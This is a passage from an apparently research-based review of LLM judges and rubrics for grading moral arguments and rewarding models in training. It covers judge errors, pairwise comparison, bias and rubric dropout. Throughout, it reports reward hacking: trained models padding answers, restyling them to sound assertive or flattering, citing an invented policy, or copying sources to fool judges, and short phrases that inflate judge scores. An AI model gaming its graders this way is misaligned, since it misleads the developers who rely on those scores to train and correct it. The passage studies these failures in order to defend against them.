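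Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that these rubrics can't properly test whether an argument is coherent or free of fallacies. They also note that nobody has given people and models the same analysis task, so a score of 60% could be above or below what a person would achieve. The philosophers' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 come closest to a human baseline, but they cover 30 cases and arguments of about 500 words.

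### Rating the argument and its parts

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, politics, AI safety and similar subjects, and experts rated how good each critique was. This is a narrower task than grading a whole moral analysis. They reasoned that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion; for example, a defender of utilitarianism can recognise a serious objection to it.

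The experts rated every critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways. Centrality is how much the attacked claim matters to the text, and strength is how successfully the critique attacks it. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning. "Dead weight" is content that contributes nothing, and "single issue" is whether the critique sticks to one point. The overall rating is a rubric-guided score that starts from strength multiplied by centrality, which the expert then adjusts for insight, errors and padding.

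One of the judges made a basic mistake even though the judgment was split into these parts. One text is an attempt to derive an "ought" from facts alone, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought".

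The objection fails because the first premise only reports a belief, and someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept it. The second premise introduces the "ought", since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too. Another critique in the dataset makes this point.

| Rating | Bad critique: three experts | Bad critique: Claude Opus 4 | Good critique: three experts |
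| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| **Overall** | **0.00–0.05** | **0.9** | **0.95–1.00** |

Claude Opus 4 misread the first premise, which raised its ratings for strength, correctness and overall quality. It gave all seven ratings in a single response. Separate checks might have done better, but a judge can't assess either strength or correctness here without understanding the premise. If a judge makes this mistake regularly, grading the critique again won't help, because the error is bias rather than noise. Cooper and colleagues describe this kind of failure as fairly typical, because the model reached a conclusion without thinking much, though this was one of that model's largest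 errors. Showing models worked examples prevented some such failures.

Adding up the experts' own ratings would also be misleading. With six equally weighted dimensions, and dead weight counted in reverse, the Aunt Dahlia critique would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67, for being clear, focused, concise and aimed at the right target. A rambling critique that completely refutes a text but is 70% wrong, half unclear, half padding and spread over several issues would score 0.55. Under the experts' instructions, a critique like the rambling one should get about 0.5 overall, and the Aunt Dahlia critique should get 0.

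Multiplying strength by centrality avoids this error, because a zero on either makes the product zero. It also helps because raters often agreed about how much damage a critique did but not about whether it was a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product to score models.

But a model could exploit the product if it were the only training target. Under the instructions, a critique with one correct argument should generally keep the same product even if the other 90% of it is wrong, so a model could raise ten objections and score well even if only one worked. The correctness and overall ratings would penalize this, so a developer would have to keep them in the reward.

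### How far experts agree

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues take the gaps between them and combine them:

loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

If an expert found a critique very unclear, the loss counts only the gaps between the model's and the expert's clarity and overall ratings, weighted equally. Claude Opus 4's ratings of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique have a loss of 0.73 against the main rater's, compared with its average loss of 0.242 across the dataset.

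On 209 critiques rated by two of the experts, the loss between their ratings averaged 0.139. GPT-5, the best model tested, had a loss of 0.208 on the same critiques. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Extra "thinking" made little difference, which the researchers tentatively attribute to companies training it mostly on mathematics and code.

To examine disagreement more closely, four experts independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The group then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Each expert's average distance from the group's final ratings was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 after it. Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting a different amount of detail. The experts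 agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of a text arguing that the state should enforce ethnic mixing in every residential district, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. All four experts rated the critique fully central and almost perfectly clear, and their ratings for correctness were close, from 0.75 to 0.87. But their ratings for strength ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, and their overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70. They couldn't agree on how far the original text had already taken that right into account.

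Separate ratings are useful here because they show exactly where the experts disagree, but they don't settle the disagreement. A rubric could still hide it by adding the disputed rating to several that everyone accepts. Another remaining dispute was over how compelling the experts found an imagined case about two people without legs, one born that way and one whose government had removed them. More instruction would not have resolved this dispute, because it depended on what each expert found intuitive.

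The experts were also a small group, and one of them rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more. An expert needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text. At ten minutes each, an expert would take 25,000 hours to rate the 150,000 answers graded in the medical training run.

The dataset gives a small hint of what would happen if critiques were selected for high ratings from a judge. The researchers generated many critiques with language models, had their best judges rate them, and added some of the top-rated ones to the dataset. Some deserved their high ratings and others did not. The researchers picked the final examples by hand and don't report how many were overrated, so the judges' error rate can't be calculated from them. They also warn that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while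 the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well on the dataset by recognising who wrote a critique, which wouldn't help it compare critiques that all came from the same model.

### Should anyone optimize for plausibility?

Some people who work on AI and philosophy object to training on graders' approval at all. They argue that people who start out confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the route they take. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers, for example, have reached very different conclusions. Training a model to produce whatever seems plausible therefore gives little assurance that it will arrive at the truth. After such training, a convincing argument is also no longer evidence that the model is good at philosophy. On this view, developers should train models in some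 other way, find independent reasons to think them competent, and use plausibility only to catch errors.

The main reply is that there is no other way. A model could imitate human philosophers, but they too wrote what seemed plausible to them. It could learn from questions where people are confident of the answer, but it would then have to generalize to questions where they aren't. Consistency checks capture only part of plausibility. Training a model in a setting where good philosophy helps it succeed at something else sounds better, but nobody knows what that setting would be. Even a person thinking alone keeps the ideas that seem good.

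The reply is right that the process has to rely on someone's approval at some point, but using approval to check an argument a few times puts far less pressure on the grader than rewarding approval over hundreds of rounds of training. The comparison with a person thinking alone also overlooks a difference the reply concedes. That person is as capable when judging ideas as when producing them, but a model in training may become better at writing convincing arguments than the judge is at seeing through them. In the medical experiments, models learned to exploit the weaker judge much more than the stronger one.

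The objection applies to both kinds of grader. A rubric-free judge rewards plausibility directly. A decomposed rubric can include checks that depend less on plausibility, such as whether the argument misstates a fact or draws an invalid inference, but its criteria for whether a premise is acceptable or an objection is serious still depend on what seems plausible to the judge. The choice of philosophers also matters, because a panel of analytic philosophers and a panel of phenomenologists might each dismiss the other's best work as hardly philosophy, and a model would learn to write for whichever panel had produced its rewards.

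Carlsmith offers a view of ethics that makes the objection less severe. On this view, there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to a new question, such as whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong, but people may still want AI systems to extend them in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. If so, human approval is closer to the real target in ethics than in physics. But what people would endorse on reflection can differ from what a grader approves after ten minutes, and different people might endorse different things.

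Carlsmith also expects that sufficiently advanced models will become capable of good philosophy by default, so the harder problem is getting them to use that ability. This would favour light optimization, because if a model can already write a good moral argument, choosing among a few attempts may be enough. A developer could then avoid the kind of long training run in which the medical model's answers got worse.

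### What probably carries over

Of the findings from medicine, padding is the most likely to carry over to moral arguments. Like medical rubrics, moral rubrics give most of their weight to things an answer can include, and longer reasoning scored higher even before any training. Moral arguments may be easier to pad than scientific answers, because most criteria in the climbing rubric require only a mention, while science criteria often require a derivation.

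It is less clear that readers would think the padded arguments worse. In creative writing, judges almost always preferred the model trained on a weighted sum, but in science they disagreed about it, and philosophers might disagree too. Someone for whom moral thinking mostly means noticing everyone affected could welcome the longer answer, while someone who wants to see a conclusion established would probably find it tedious.

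False credit from judges may well be a bigger problem in ethics than in medicine, because the most important criteria in ethics require the judge to follow an argument. Claude Opus 4 failed to do this when it made its mistake about Aunt Dahlia. The wrong critique is short and confident, and it resembles a familiar objection to arguments that derive an "ought" from an "is". A model rewarded for such objections would learn to produce more of them.

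The advantage of rubric-guided overall scores over weighted sums is harder to extend to moral arguments. It was large in medicine and dialogue but small in science, and it depends on the judge weighing the criteria sensibly. The Aunt Dahlia case counts against both methods, because adding up the experts' accurate ratings would give a worthless critique 0.67, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 overall. It is still unknown which of these errors is more common among moral arguments, and which a model would learn to exploit sooner.

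Researchers could test this with existing materials. They could train two copies of a model on the public scenarios in *MoReBench* with the same criteria and the same judge, using a weighted sum for one copy and an overall score for the other. Philosophers who hadn't seen the rubrics could then rate both models' arguments on all or a sample of the benchmark's 500 private scenarios. The agreement that Cooper and colleagues found suggests such ratings would be consistent enough to detect a large decline. The ratings would be less useful for arguments that depend on a contested intuition, and for those it would be better to publish the spread of ratings than an average.

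## Comparing two arguments instead of scoring one

In most of the training experiments so far, the grader scored each answer separately. A grader can also read two arguments on the same question and say which is better, and a developer can turn many such preferences into a ranking or a training reward. Comparing arguments changes which mistakes the grader makes, but it doesn't settle whether the grader should use a list of criteria, because it can compare two arguments as wholes or one criterion at a time.

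### From preferences to a scale

The standard way to turn preferences into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument a strength and assumes that

probability that X beats Y = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

where x and y are the strengths of X and Y. Suppose a judge compares arguments about Maya many times, and prefers X to Y in 75% of comparisons and Y to Z in two thirds. X is then stronger than Y by ln 3, or 1.10, and Y is stronger than Z by ln 2, or 0.69. The model predicts that X will beat Z six times out of seven, even if the judge never saw those two together. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing.

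Developers often use this formula to train a reward model, which learns to score each answer so that the gaps between scores match people's preferences. They then use the scores to train a chatbot. The comparisons happen only during data collection, and afterwards the reward model scores answers one at a time.

A judge can also compare answers during training, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge reads each pair in both orders. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these comparisons by choosing one answer from each group at random and comparing the others only with that one.

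### What comparison removes

A judge that scores arguments separately has to apply the same scale every time. If it is stricter on one occasion than another, the scores are misleading. When it reads two arguments together, a change in strictness affects both and cancels out.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures how much comparison helps when judges rank whole AI systems. It estimates how reliable a single judge could become with unlimited questions. A value of 1 means that the choice of judge doesn't affect the ranking, and lower values mean that individual judges favour particular systems. With scores from 0 to 5, the limit was between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the question set. With comparisons in both orders, it was 0.986. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the panel that gave the scores included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and the comparison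 test covered only 11 systems. Six current judges reached 0.80 to 0.93 with scores.

Comparison also removes most ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to chatbot requests from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers, both answers got the same score. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, it called only 3.9% of them ties.

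Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over random choice each format achieved, treating a stored reference score as the truth. Scoring the answers separately achieved 21.1% of that improvement, and comparing them directly achieved 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but the reference favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer in 78.5% of comparisons. GPT-5 could often identify the better answer, but its separate scores were too coarse to reflect the difference.

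Comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four answers to each request. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement by comparing and 79.8% by scoring, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% and 26.2%. These tests covered only 40 and 100 requests, and a larger but incomplete set of comparisons among four answers had favoured comparison. A developer who plans to use best-of-n selection would have to try both formats with the intended judge and number of answers.

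Reinforcement learning may also benefit less from comparison than Anand's figures suggest. It compares scores only within each group, so the benefit depends on whether the judge puts those arguments in the right order. For academic papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison placed papers more accurately on the scale but didn't order them more accurately.

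### What deliberate styling does

Comparing two arguments does not remove a preference that the judge applies to every pair. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. If length were unrelated to quality, this win rate would give the longer text an advantage of 1.05 in the Bradley–Terry model, almost as large as X's lead over Y. Some of the longer summaries may have been better, though, so 74% is not a pure measure of bias.

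In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on ordinary pairs of answers and on adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary, scored | Ordinary, compared | Adversarial, scored | Adversarial, compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
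| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Every judge did better with comparison on ordinary pairs but worse on adversarial ones. The drop on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for current judges.

Jeong and colleagues then read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and chosen that answer anyway. Having the judge assess each answer separately before comparing the two raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%.

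Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested style more directly, using four openly available judges. They took pairs of chatbot answers and had the losing one rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the content. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judge compared the two answers and 9% when it scored each one separately. When they made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

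Scores don't seem to be robust merely because they are coarse and respond to very little. In another test, where some answers broke formatting instructions, both scores and comparisons could usually identify the better answer. When the worse answer sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores stayed about as accurate.

When both answers followed every instruction, the scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, but judges that compared the answers called a tie on only 2% to 7%. The tied scores were correct here, unlike Landesberg's, which hid real differences. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, similarly found that two small judges kept naming winners between answers that averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of their verdicts contradicted their own majority verdict for the same pair. The order of the answers varied between runs, so some of these reversals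 may come from order rather than chance.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way, since it found scoring much easier to attack than comparison. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that would make a small judge model rate any text more favorably. Adding one four-word phrase to summaries raised their average score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. The most effective phrase against comparisons raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can exploit inputs the judge handles poorly, but in a comparison it has to work whatever the other text is.

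These results are compatible if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to differences that already influence it. A small difference in quality that coarse scores would hide can then decide the verdict, as can a small difference in tone when two arguments are about equally good. A meaningless phrase may lose most of its effect once the judge has a normal text to compare it with. This explanation goes beyond what the experiments tested, but it would explain why a judge can do well on ordinary pairs and still be easy to fool with style.

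For training, the findings about style probably matter more than those about meaningless phrases. A model already varies its tone between answers, so training can easily reinforce whichever tone wins, but the model would rarely produce a strange four-word phrase by chance. Comparing answers doesn't stop more elaborate tricks either, since the chatbot that cited an invented policy also fooled a judge that compared answers.

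*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that fluency, formatting or a confident tone can also influence human experts when they choose between two medical answers.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

Jia and colleagues combine comparison with a decomposed rubric. Their judge reads both answers, identifies how they differ, and follows a general guideline to write weighted criteria about those differences. It then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A formula outside the judge takes the weighted average of these scores, as it would with a checklist's yes-or-no verdicts.

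In the ten-criterion rubric's example about Maya, argument A reasons well about her promise, while argument B mentions everyone affected but doesn't support its conclusion. If the judge gives support a weight of 3, objections 3 and coverage 4, and finds A much better on support (2), somewhat better on objections (1) and much worse on coverage (−2), A wins by a weighted average of 0.1. If it instead finds A only somewhat better on support (1), B wins by 0.2. The judge can record how much better A's reasoning is, which a yes-or-no checklist can't do, but coverage can still make up for poor support.

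Writing the criteria after reading both answers seems to make judges more accurate. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, accuracy was 90.7% with criteria written this way and 86.2% with criteria written from the question alone. This approach also avoids training the model against a single fixed list, and developers can use similar comparisons to find new criteria during training.

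Across four such tests, the full system averaged 89.4%, compared with 86.1% when the same judge scored answers separately under the same guideline. Jia and colleagues then trained a chatbot with each of three rewards. Its average score on five public tests was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with comparisons. The gains varied by test, and on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, the model trained on comparisons did slightly worse than the one trained on the reward model.

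This is useful evidence that comparison can improve training with a rubric. It is weaker evidence about the dispute between rubrics and overall judgment, because none of the three rewards was an overall comparison by the same judge. Jia and colleagues also left testing their judge against systematic attacks to future work. They report that the model trained on comparisons took clearer stances and hedged less, which they regard as an improvement. It may be one, but an assertive style also helped otherwise losing answers win in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues.

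### Two critiques of the same position

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) is the closest to ethics of the studies that compare the two formats. It tested a model adjusted to emphasise particular values. The adjusted model had win rates of 55% to 65% when judges compared responses, while its scores on a scale from 0 to 10 barely changed. But the judges only had to say which response emphasised a value more, which is easier than saying which argues better.

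Comparison looks most promising when both arguments address the same position and reach the same conclusion. The judge's opinion of that conclusion then favours neither one, and a good critique may help the judge see what is wrong with a bad one. If Claude Opus 4 had read the good and bad critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument side by side, it might have noticed the error in the bad one. Nobody has tested this, and comparison wouldn't help if every critique made the same mistake.

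### Arguments for opposite conclusions

When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, the judge's own moral view can decide between them. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions that divide people, including 143 moral dilemmas and personal conflicts. The models often stayed neutral when they answered directly, but they took sides much more often when they judged short arguments for the two positions, whether they compared the arguments or scored them separately. Taking a side can be right, since one argument may be better than the other, and the judges did pay attention to reasoning and presentation. Still, a model's neutral answers don't show that it will judge neutrally.

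Models have fairly stable moral views that could influence such verdicts. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models about 20 dilemmas, each worded in many equivalent ways, and placed each model's view of each dilemma on a scale from −1 (follow a moral rule) to 1 (break it for the greater good). A model's view of a dilemma typically shifted by only about 0.14 between equivalent wordings, while its views of different dilemmas ranged across the whole scale.

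Suppose a judge believes that Maya should report her colleague and therefore prefers that side 75% of the time when the arguments are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model would score every argument for reporting 1.10 higher than an equally good argument against it. Training would make such arguments more common, and a developer could easily mistake this for better reasoning.

One remedy is to compare only arguments for the same conclusion. But arguments for an indefensible conclusion would then compete only with each other, and the best of them would be rewarded as much as the best argument for a sensible conclusion. Another remedy is to test the judge beforehand on arguments for both sides that experts consider equally good, as *MoReBench* did for its rubrics.

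### Swapping the order

Judges often favour an argument because of where it appears. In Anand's tests, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The usual check is to show the judge each pair in both orders. When Jia and colleagues tested their judge, they accepted a preference only if both orders gave the same winner and otherwise recorded a tie.

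Judging each pair again with the order swapped doubles the number of judgments and detects only position bias. An argument keeps its length, tone and conclusion when its position changes, so a judge that favours any of these will give the same verdict both times.

The wording of the question can also affect the judge's answer. Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna, without extra reasoning, tended to endorse whatever course of action a question proposed. This tendency measured 0.42, where 1 is the maximum, even after Huang balanced the order of the options and their labels. A judge asked "Is A better than B?" might favour A for the same reason, so "Which is better?" seems safer.

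### When preferences form a cycle

A judge may prefer X to Y and Y to Z, yet fail to prefer X to Z. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 7.6% of cases with a large Llama 3 model and 10.8% with a smaller one, using general chatbot answers. Moral arguments could produce cycles even if the judge makes no mistakes, because they can be good in different ways:

| Rank | Support | Replies to objections | Coverage |
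| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

If the judge prefers whichever argument is better on more criteria, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two criteria to one. No set of strengths can reproduce these three preferences. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three arguments the same strength. This is a reasonable summary, but it hides the judge's clear preference in every pair.

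The shortcut of comparing every answer in a group with one chosen at random handles cycles worse, because the argument that training rewards depends on which answer is chosen. If X is chosen, Z beats it and Y loses to it, so training favours Z over Y, although the judge prefers Y to Z. If Y is chosen instead, X comes out ahead of Z.

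## Hidden, rotating and randomly sampled criteria

Whether a grader scores arguments or compares them, its standard usually stays the same throughout training, so the model has hundreds of rounds to adapt to it. Examiners face a similar problem, and they keep the questions secret and change them every year. Developers can do something similar in four ways:

| Design | What the developer does |
| --- | --- |
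| Hidden fixed rubric | Shows the criteria only to the judge and never changes them |
| Random subset | Scores each round on a new random selection from one list |
| Changing criteria | Adds or rewords criteria as the model's answers change |
| Reserved criteria | Keeps some criteria for a final test, so they never affect training |

Criteria held out of training measure damage but don't prevent it. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used held-out criteria from physicians to show that medical answers had become worse. Hiding, sampling and changing the criteria are meant to make the training score itself harder to exploit.

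### Why hiding the text does little

The models in earlier experiments learned to game rubrics without seeing them, because the scores gave them enough information. Suppose a model writes 16 arguments about Maya, eight of them mention the company's owners, and the arguments otherwise score equally on the ten criteria. Those eight score 0.1 more than the rest, which puts them 0.05 above the group's average. Training then makes arguments like them more likely, even if the model hasn't worked out that a criterion about owners exists.

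Generic criteria are even easier to discover. *Rubric Dropout* points out that lines such as "well-organized" recur in many rubrics, so a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the same reward on many questions. Wang and colleagues' model likewise learned to collect the planted bonus in six of eight runs without being told which feature earned it.

People reconstruct secret standards too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in Germany that collected volunteers' credit data to work out a secret credit-scoring formula. A borrower sees only a handful of results, far fewer than the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which received scores for more than 150,000 answers.

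Hiding a rubric's text stops a writer from copying its phrases into an argument. But it doesn't protect against best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring argument whether or not the writer knew why it would score well.

### Scoring a random part of the list

*Rubric Dropout*, released in August 2026, tests a simple way to make the score less predictable. At each training step, the researchers drop a random share of each question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the usual weighted score from the rest. The judge still checks the whole list in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

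The judge has to score all the answers to a question on the same sampled criteria. Argument A about Maya reasons well but mentions few of the people affected, while argument B mentions all of them but doesn't support its conclusion. If the judge scored A on the last five of the ten criteria and B on criteria 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, A would get 0.2 and B would get 1.0. Most of that gap would come from the difference in criteria, so at each step the researchers draw one set per question and use it for all 16 answers.

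Sampling doesn't change which argument the rubric favours on average. With all ten criteria, B leads A by 0.8 to 0.6. If only five criteria are kept, B wins in 166 of the 252 possible selections, A wins in 30, and they tie in 56. B's average lead is still 0.2. *Rubric Dropout* proves a general version of this: before the training algorithm rescales the scores within a group, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor and doesn't otherwise change the average signal.

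What dropout adds is noise, and some leads become noisier than others. If f is the share of criteria dropped, the variance of an answer's lead over its group is

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

Suppose one argument leads by 4 points because of a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. At 50% dropout, both leads average 2 points, but the first is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement. They present this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

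They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reference judge that cost 20 times as much, graded the models on separate tests with different criteria. Without dropout, the largest model (8 billion parameters) reached its highest reference score in medicine, 31.2%, near step 240. That score then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In science, the model's reference score fell from its peak by 21.5 points by step 600 without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%, so dropout prevented less than a quarter of the decline.

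The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping 50% of the criteria did not improve the smallest model's score in medicine. Dropping 60% for the 8B medical model left its score half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most lowered the score by 1.2 points, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to game.

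One repeated experiment makes the medical gains look less secure. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the researchers trained the 4B medical model twice at 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The larger gains in science are harder to attribute to chance.

Dropout also barely changed the best score each model reached. The 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% without dropout, 30.9% with 30% dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. The method would therefore help little if a developer can tell when quality peaks, and it is mainly useful to someone who trains for too long. Even then, it leaves most of the false credit in place. Late in the 8B medical run without dropout, the training judge passed and the reference judge rejected 40.4% of all criteria, and 50% dropout only reduced this share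 to 37.2%.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) independently found similar gains. They trained a 4B model with a different judge, and dropout raised its late-training scores on four tests of chat, science and medicine by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

Xia and colleagues' own method did better on three of the four tests and about as well on the medical one. It sorts the criteria into dimensions, compares the answers within each dimension, and gives every dimension equal influence. If A and B were the only two arguments in a group, A would win on support and objections, B would win on coverage, and A would come out ahead. Adding more coverage criteria wouldn't change this result, but would extend B's lead under a weighted sum. Random sampling makes the score less predictable but doesn't correct a list that overweights one quality.

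### Copies on the list and gaps in it

Sampling also works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. Suppose three lines in Maya's rubric reward any mention of fairness to honest colleagues, in different words. If the developer drops each line independently with a probability of 50%, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same sentence. If the developer drops or keeps the three lines as one block, they all disappear 50% of the time. If the developer instead drops exactly five of ten criteria at random, all three disappear only 8.3% of the time.

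*Rubric Dropout* groups criteria into such blocks by how similar their wording is. Dropping whole blocks beat dropping single criteria by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. However, the largest gain comes from one pair of runs of the 4B medical model, and in an earlier pair, dropping single criteria did better by 1.1 points. Wording is also an imperfect way to group ethical criteria. "Considers the effect on workplace trust" and "mentions the honest colleagues" have few words in common, but one sentence could satisfy both.

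No sampling method can add a quality that is missing from the list. None of Maya's ten criteria covers whether the argument stays on the question, so none of the 252 selections does either, and an argument loses no points for digressing in any round. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, omissions caused much of the harm, even with a strong judge. *RubricArmor* points out that dropout does not repair a rubric's defects.

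Xia and colleagues try to fill the gaps in a rubric with an overall judgment. They take the score from a reward model trained on people's preferences, remove the part that the rubric's dimensions can predict, and add what remains as one more dimension. On chat requests, this worked better than using either score alone or adding the two. The remainder may include qualities the rubric left out, but it may also include the reward model's bias toward length or a confident tone.

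### Criteria that change with the model

A developer can also look for missing criteria during training, when the model's answers start to reveal them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rubric written by people. At each step, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons per question yield about eight new criteria after merging duplicates.

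In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for stating that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this, but one adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about the solubility of the product. Both get full marks under the original rubric, while a criterion written after comparing them could penalize the digression.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The first three columns below come from training on general requests, and the last comes from training on expert science and mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

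| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Overall mark without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Same rubric plus new criteria | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria helped on every test, but the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points when adjusted for length. Much of the improvement may come from longer answers, a familiar way to exploit a rubric. The fixed rubric also beat the overall mark on every measure, but a different judge gave the overall marks, which may explain part of the difference.

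Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. If true quality is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, the training update the model receives differs from the one it should receive by at most a constant times the total weight of the unlisted criteria. Listing more of the right criteria, with the right weights, lowers this limit. The proof covers only a single update, so errors could still accumulate across updates. The weighted sum is also a doubtful assumption in ethics, where a reply to an objection may be worth little if the premises don't support the conclusion.

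In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing criteria to train a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. A language model reads all the answers to a question and writes new criteria that reward strengths the rubric has missed and penalize tricks that have begun to appear. One such trick was copying source passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system deletes new criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those on which scores differ most, up to a fixed number.

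Reinforcement learning improved the model by 6.4 to 16.0 points on four tests, but the changing criteria account for only a small part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average score was up to 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training continued.

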